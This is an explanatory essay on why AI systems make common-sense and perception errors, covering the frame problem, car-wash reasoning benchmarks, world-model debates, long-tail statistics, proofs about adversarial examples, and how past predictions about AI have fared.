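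The picture must also contain the relevant information. It did at Kenwood, where reviewers cancelled the alert. The evaluators of the robot hand couldn't see depth, so taking more care would have helped them little.

Driverless cars need answers quickly, so there must be enough staff to handle their requests. Suppose 20 people can each handle one request a minute, and the cars normally send a total of five a minute, which leaves the staff plenty of time. If a power cut raises the total to 50 a minute, the queue grows by 30 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits a quarter of an hour. Unfamiliar situations tend to affect many cars at once, as in San Francisco, so a staff large enough for an average day will be too small when the cars most need help.

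### Whole classes and single instances

A repair removes a whole class of failures if it also works on cases that nobody has listed. Some repairs to simulators come close. Once Sims's program stopped creating energy from fast movement, no creature of any shape could exploit that error. Randomising the friction likewise stops policies from depending on one exact value, including in ways the engineers never thought of. Adversarial training targets a precisely defined class of attacks, those that change the input by less than a fixed amount, but such attacks still make the most robust classifiers on the leaderboard get wrong about a fifth of the inputs they otherwise classify correctly.

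Adding pictures of rolling Marines, training on stickers or telling a robot that it has wheels fixes one specific failure. Broad training data does the same on a much larger scale, and has fixed so many failures that the remaining ones can be hard to find. That may be good enough for most uses, but it is less reassuring for a security camera, because an intruder needs only one remaining failure. Training against a robot's own failures, or against the policy that exploits a simulator, also fixes failures one at a time, but it finds the next one automatically.

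Abstention and human review do not correct the model's errors, but they prevent some of the harm. They can cover a wider class of errors than any change to the model. If a reviewer recognises that a gun detector has raised a false alarm, a cancellation that replaces the original alert on every phone works equally well for a crisp bag, an umbrella or an object never before mistaken for a gun. Review does not help when the detector misses a real gun, because there is no alert to review.

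## Are there reasons in principle why such failures must persist?

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that no repair will ever be enough, because of the nature of common sense, the variety of the world or the geometry of pictures. But a brain is also a finite system that learned much of what it knows, so any argument that would also rule out human common sense must be wrong. An argument that applies to AI systems but not to people may show only that one design can't succeed, not that no learning system can.

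### The frame problem

The oldest of these arguments began as a problem in logic. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two early AI researchers, wanted programs to work out the effects of actions from written rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the difficulty with an example that has two rules, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving it changes its position. If someone paints an object red and then carries it into the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is still red, because they don't rule out that moving an object also changes its colour. A programmer can add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour, but with 100 actions and 1,000 properties, the program would need almost 100,000 such rules.

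Logicians dealt with this by letting the program assume that nothing changes unless it has information to the contrary. This was difficult because in ordinary logic new information never cancels an old conclusion, but here it sometimes must. If the object lands in a pot of paint, for example, the program has to drop its conclusion that the object's colour is unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

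Philosophers used the name "frame problem" for something wider. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Daniel Dennett imagined a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The bomb is on the same wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. The robot knows where the bomb is but hasn't worked out that it will move. A second robot is designed to deduce all the consequences of its plan, and it is still deducing facts about the walls and the wagon's wheels when the bomb explodes. A third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, and the bomb explodes while it is still adding to its list of things to ignore.

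A system can't check everything that might matter, and it seems to need to know what matters before it can limit its checks to that. More knowledge doesn't help. Dennett writes that "a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff" unless it can find the right facts at the right time.

People don't fully solve this problem either. Someone who carefully plans how to get a piano upstairs may still run into an obstacle they could have foreseen. But as the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected, pointing to human limits doesn't explain how people pick out the relevant facts as often as they do.

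A better reply is that the argument is about systems that store facts as separate sentences and search through them. A neural network, by contrast, does the same amount of arithmetic for each word or image patch however many facts it has learned, and training has adjusted that arithmetic so that whatever usually matters affects the answer. So it would not sit outside the room endlessly checking facts, although a model that reasons at length in words can come close. Training doesn't guarantee that the relevant fact will affect the answer in a given case, but researchers can measure how often it does.

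### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a question spread across social media: I want to wash my car and the car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive? The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a test of 53 models in which only five were right every time. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) calls the question a modern example of the frame problem, since the asker never mentions where the car is. *ProRAC* (2025) reports that language models' mistakes about actions often fall under the frame problem or two related problems, missing an indirect effect (as the first robot did with the bomb) and missing a precondition (as with the car).

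Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking to a car wash at different distances, and compared this with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that understood that the car has to be at the car wash would prefer driving there at any distance. Instead, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both errands. The need to bring the car only shifted that preference by a roughly constant amount, which a short distance outweighed. Six of the seven models switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

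Correct answers can mislead too, because a model that always recommends driving will answer the car wash question correctly. So the researchers wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by only a word or two, such as "couch" instead of "lamp", so that a hidden requirement applies to only one question in each pair. They compared how often a model chose the option that meets the requirement when the requirement applied and when it didn't.

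| | Requirement applies | Requirement doesn't apply | Difference (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| People | 96% | 10% | 87 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |

One model did about as well as people, even though the researchers had kept only questions on which people largely agreed, which inflates the human score. None of the ten models tested is among the strongest of late 2026.

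Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions about impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could prompt a model to start calculating. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The score is weak evidence about everyday use, because the researchers selected questions that a strong model had failed. GLM-5.1 identified the problem but went ahead anyway on 44% of the questions, and refused on only 27%. When Wu and colleagues asked about the underlying fact in cases of this kind, without the distracting task, the models often answered correctly.

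Prompts can bring out such knowledge, but not reliably. A prompt that made one model work through intermediate steps raised its score on the car-wash question from 0% to 85%. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same method scored 100% in a ten-line prompt but 0–30% inside a 60-line prompt of the kind companies use. Some apparent gains come from making models more cautious in general. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions with a hidden requirement, but didn't improve its score on the paired questions.

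So the frame problem still causes errors, but their pattern doesn't suggest that it is impossible to overcome. The error rate is high on questions chosen to raise it and varies greatly between models, and one model has already reached the human level on the paired questions.

### Skill and the body

In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, the philosopher Dreyfus (2007) drew the more radical conclusion that common sense is a skill of responding to what a situation calls for, which people acquire by acting, rather than a store of facts. A teacher, for example, ignores the chalk dust in the corners, attends to the marks on the blackboard, and opens a window when the room gets too warm, all without consulting stored facts. AI researchers had hoped to handle relevance by describing typical situations, such as a birthday party, and listing the facts that matter in each. But a program would then need to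 recognise which situation it was in, which again requires knowing which features are relevant, and so on without end.

What stands out to people depends on their needs, their size and how they move. A machine that shared their common sense would therefore need "a model of a body very much like ours", which Dreyfus thought nobody had a chance of building.

Dreyfus was probably right that experts can't write down everything they know as rules. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, argue that machines can get this knowledge another way. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue stored 700,000 games by grandmasters and gave a bonus to moves that strong players had often made, and won with, in the same position. The moves already reflected the players' skill, so nobody had to turn it into rules. In a broadly similar way, language models learn from what people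 wrote, and robot policies learn from recorded movements.

Language models borrow their sense of what matters from people who have bodies, as a sceptic can point out, but that doesn't explain why they should fail. Borrowing isn't always necessary, either. DeepMind's AlphaZero became far better at chess than Deep Blue by playing against itself, and four-legged robots learn to walk by trial and error.

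Recent results with robots support about half of Dreyfus's view. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, followed open-ended instructions much better than the best specialised robot policy, but was much worse at precise movements. Interpreting a task apparently doesn't require a body, at least when people with bodies have written so much about it. Precise movements, such as threading a needle, still take practice that reading can't replace.

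### World models and structured knowledge

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta and founded AMI Labs, makes the narrower claim that language models are the wrong design. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that a system that acts intelligently has to predict the consequences of its actions, and that language models are "completely incapable of doing this". He makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where much of the work is manipulating symbols. He thinks language models are "just never going to get there" on everyday common sense and planning.

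According to Brown University (2026), he wants systems to learn a world model from video and other sensor data, and to plan by predicting the result of each possible action. He thinks predicting every pixel of the next picture won't work because most details of the physical world are unpredictable, so his networks predict an abstract summary that leaves those details out.

LeCun also argues from the amount of data. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimates that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text that would take 170,000 years to read. But in 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he put a child's visual data and the public text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes each. If the amounts are equal, the argument depends instead on whether seeing teaches things that text leaves out.

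It probably does, but "completely incapable" is too strong. GPT-6 Astra did better than the volunteers on FlowBench's questions about moved objects in real scenes, though these test geometry more than physics. Leading models now also train on pictures, so the argument applies less well to them than to models trained only on text. LeCun's alternative isn't clearly ahead. He says that V-JEPA models can already flag physically impossible events in video, but V-JEPA 2's results on IntPhys 2 depended heavily on how researchers tested it.

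Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis recommend a different remedy in their book *Rebooting AI* (2019). They want systems to start with basic concepts of time, space and causality, and to combine learning with explicitly structured knowledge, because a network that has learned only statistical patterns may not apply a fact consistently. The taxi network that contained a good map of Manhattan and still got lost is some evidence for their diagnosis. However, the frame problem arises again with their remedy, because someone or something must decide which pieces of structured knowledge are relevant to each case. A compromise already in use is to have a learned system write programs, which are a very explicit form of knowledge. Claude Fable 5 learned to write programs from data, and it solved far more of the ActiveVision puzzles when it could write them.

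These arguments are about design. If LeCun is right, a system that learns from video and action will succeed where language models fail, and it will have done so by learning. Others think the current design has already succeeded. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) describes four researchers, among them the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks, who answer yes. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, so higher test scores are unlikely to end them.

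### Situations that hardly ever happen

The argument from rare events is that each kind of unusual situation is rare, but there are so many kinds that a car frequently encounters one. This argument does not depend on a theory of the mind.

Suppose that half of what a car meets consists of 5 common kinds of situation, each making up a tenth of the total. Another quarter consists of 25 kinds that make up a hundredth each, an eighth consists of 125 kinds that make up a thousandth each, and so on. At every step there are five times as many kinds, and each is ten times as rare. Suppose also that the car can handle any kind it met at least once in training and no others. After n training situations, the chance that the next one is of a new kind is

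½ × (1 − 0.1)ⁿ + ¼ × (1 − 0.01)ⁿ + ⅛ × (1 − 0.001)ⁿ + …

| Situations in training | Chance that the next is of a new kind |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.1% |
| 10,000,000 | 1.0% |

If ten times as much data only halves the share of situations that are of a new kind, cutting that share from 1% to 0.1% would take roughly 2,000 times as much data. At 1%, a fleet that meets a million situations a day still meets 10,000 such situations. This example assumes a long tail of rare situations, similar to the one in word frequencies.

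The argument's weak point is its assumption that the car fails at every kind of situation it hasn't met. Someone who has never seen a sofa on a motorway still knows what to do, because they know about sofas, motorways and collisions. If a situation consists of one of 100 objects doing one of 100 things on one of 10 kinds of road, there are 100,000 situations but only 210 parts. A system that learned the parts and how they combine could handle most situations it had never met. People learn to drive this way in a few dozen hours of practice, so the table applies only to learning one kind of situation at a time.

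Combining parts works less well when the combination changes what they mean, as with a stopped school bus. Current models handle such combinations unevenly. GPT-6 Astra could control a robot without any robot training, but many models still go along with a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon, even though both are familiar.

### Proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable

In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2019), Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every possible classifier, however it was trained. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, so it is a point in a cube with 150,528 dimensions. A classifier divides this cube into regions, one for each label. In so many dimensions, if a region fills at least half of the cube, almost every point outside it is very close to it.

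Take a label, say "cat", that the classifier gives to no more than half of the cube. The other labels then fill at least half, so almost every point labelled "cat" is close to one with another label. The proof limits the share of cat pictures that the classifier gets right and that no small change can turn into an error. That share is at most

U × e^(−πε²) ÷ (2πε)

Here ε is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the numbers. U measures how tightly cat pictures cluster and equals 1 if they are spread evenly over the cube. With U = 1 and ε = 2, fewer than one cat picture in three million is safe. A change of that length can alter each number by as little as half a percent of its range, which nobody would notice.

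But real pictures of cats are far from evenly spread through the cube. Almost every point in the cube looks like television static, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. Suppose, very roughly, that this similarity narrows each number to a tenth of its range. Photographs then fill a fraction 10^(−150,528) of the cube, U is at least 10^150,528, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 330, which is not far below the 388 needed to turn a completely black picture completely white.

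Nobody knows the true value of U for photographs, so we can't tell from the theorem whether classifiers of real pictures must have this weakness. Shafahi and colleagues also found that enlarging pictures of handwritten digits, which adds pixels but no content, did not make classifiers easier to fool. Classifiers of small photographs of animals and vehicles were easier to fool than classifiers of digits enlarged until each picture took about as many numbers to represent. This suggests that the variety of the pictures matters more than their size.

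The proof also applies to people, insofar as a person sorting pictures is a classifier. If photographs met the proof's conditions with U near 1, an invisible change could make almost any photographed cat look like something else to a person. This doesn't seem to happen, which is a good reason to doubt that photographs meet those conditions.

### How people fail

Adversarial pictures can influence people too. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool several networks at once and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. People made more mistakes than when the researchers added the same alteration upside down, so the pattern itself misled them, not just the loss of picture quality. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) gave people as long as they liked and asked, for example, which of two pictures looked more like a cat, when neither showed one. People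 picked the picture altered towards "cat" more often than they would have by chance. The influence is weak, since hardly anyone would have called either picture a cat.

People miss much bigger things when their attention is elsewhere. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris (1999) asked people to count the passes in a video of a ball game, and about half of them didn't notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the players. Trafton Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans that had a picture of a gorilla inserted into them. Twenty didn't report the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it. A guard who is busy counting people might not notice a sliding box either.

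Some human errors persist even when people know about them. For example, if two lines are the same length but one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other has arrowheads pointing outwards, they still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

Both human and machine errors therefore often come from favouring what is expected or what the task asks for. They tend to occur on different pictures, which is why the machine errors look absurd to people. More importantly, people recover more easily. Anyone told about the gorilla sees it at once when the video plays again, and anyone who doubts the lines can measure them and accept the result. But warning models about altered pictures barely improved their counts of legs and other parts, and the agent that drew a route through a hedge approved its own drawing.

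This difference in the ability to check and correct answers seems to be one of degree. Models that can run programs sometimes measure a picture and change their answer, as people do with a ruler, but much less reliably.

### How past predictions have fared

If some tasks were permanently beyond AI, predictions that named them should have held up. The most famous such prediction is partly a myth. Critics often said Dreyfus had claimed that computers would never play good chess, but Martin and Williams found that he had reported in 1965 that one program lost to a ten-year-old. His general position implied that a computer could in principle play chess, though he also listed chess among "uncomputable games", by which he meant uncomputable in practice. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Optimists did badly too. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted a computer champion within ten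 years, but it took 40.

In a 2012 essay, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy discussed a photograph of Barack Obama secretly pressing his foot on a scale while another man weighs himself. To get the joke, a viewer has to know how scales work, what the man can't see and why he might care about his weight. Karpathy wrote that computer vision was "really, really far away" from this. About 11 years later, multimodal models were explaining the photograph, although they could have learned the explanation from his essay.

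In January 2022, LeCun made the bolder prediction that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it. Chatbots were answering questions about this correctly within about a year. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he says he was surprised that a simple form of prediction works so well for text.

Other predictions look more accurate so far. In May 2022 Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. He may well be right, since robots almost never completed the hardest tasks in the RoboColosseum trials. But that would show only that the problem was still unsolved in 2029, not that learning can't solve it.

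The failed predictions mostly concerned a single question or picture, and getting one example right is much easier than getting every example of the same kind right. LeCun's table and the car wash both test whether a system keeps track of which things have to move together. Four years after LeCun's prediction, models could say what happens to the object on the table, but most still gave answers to the car wash question that would leave the car at home.
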